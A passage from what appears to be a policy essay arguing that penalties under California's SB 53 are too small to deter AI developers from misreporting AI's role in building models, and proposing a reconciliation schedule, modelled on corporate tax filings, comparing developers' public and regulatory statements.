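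Penalties have to be large enough to deter misreporting. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, about a millionth of Anthropic's valuation of almost $1 trillion in June. If misreporting saved a developer $500 million by avoiding delays, and the chance of getting caught were one in ten, the fine would have to exceed $5 billion for misreporting to lose money on average. SB 53 also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which would probably cover most estimates of AI's share. A regulator could more easily punish missing or altered records, because the facts are clearer.

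Large American corporations must file a schedule that reconciles the profits they report to shareholders with those they report to the tax authorities. In a similar schedule, AI developers would list what they told customers and investors about AI's role in building a model, beside what they told the regulator, and explain any difference. OpenAI could probably have explained its two statements about GPT-5.3-Codex in a page, but it would have had to quantify the "powerful acceleration".
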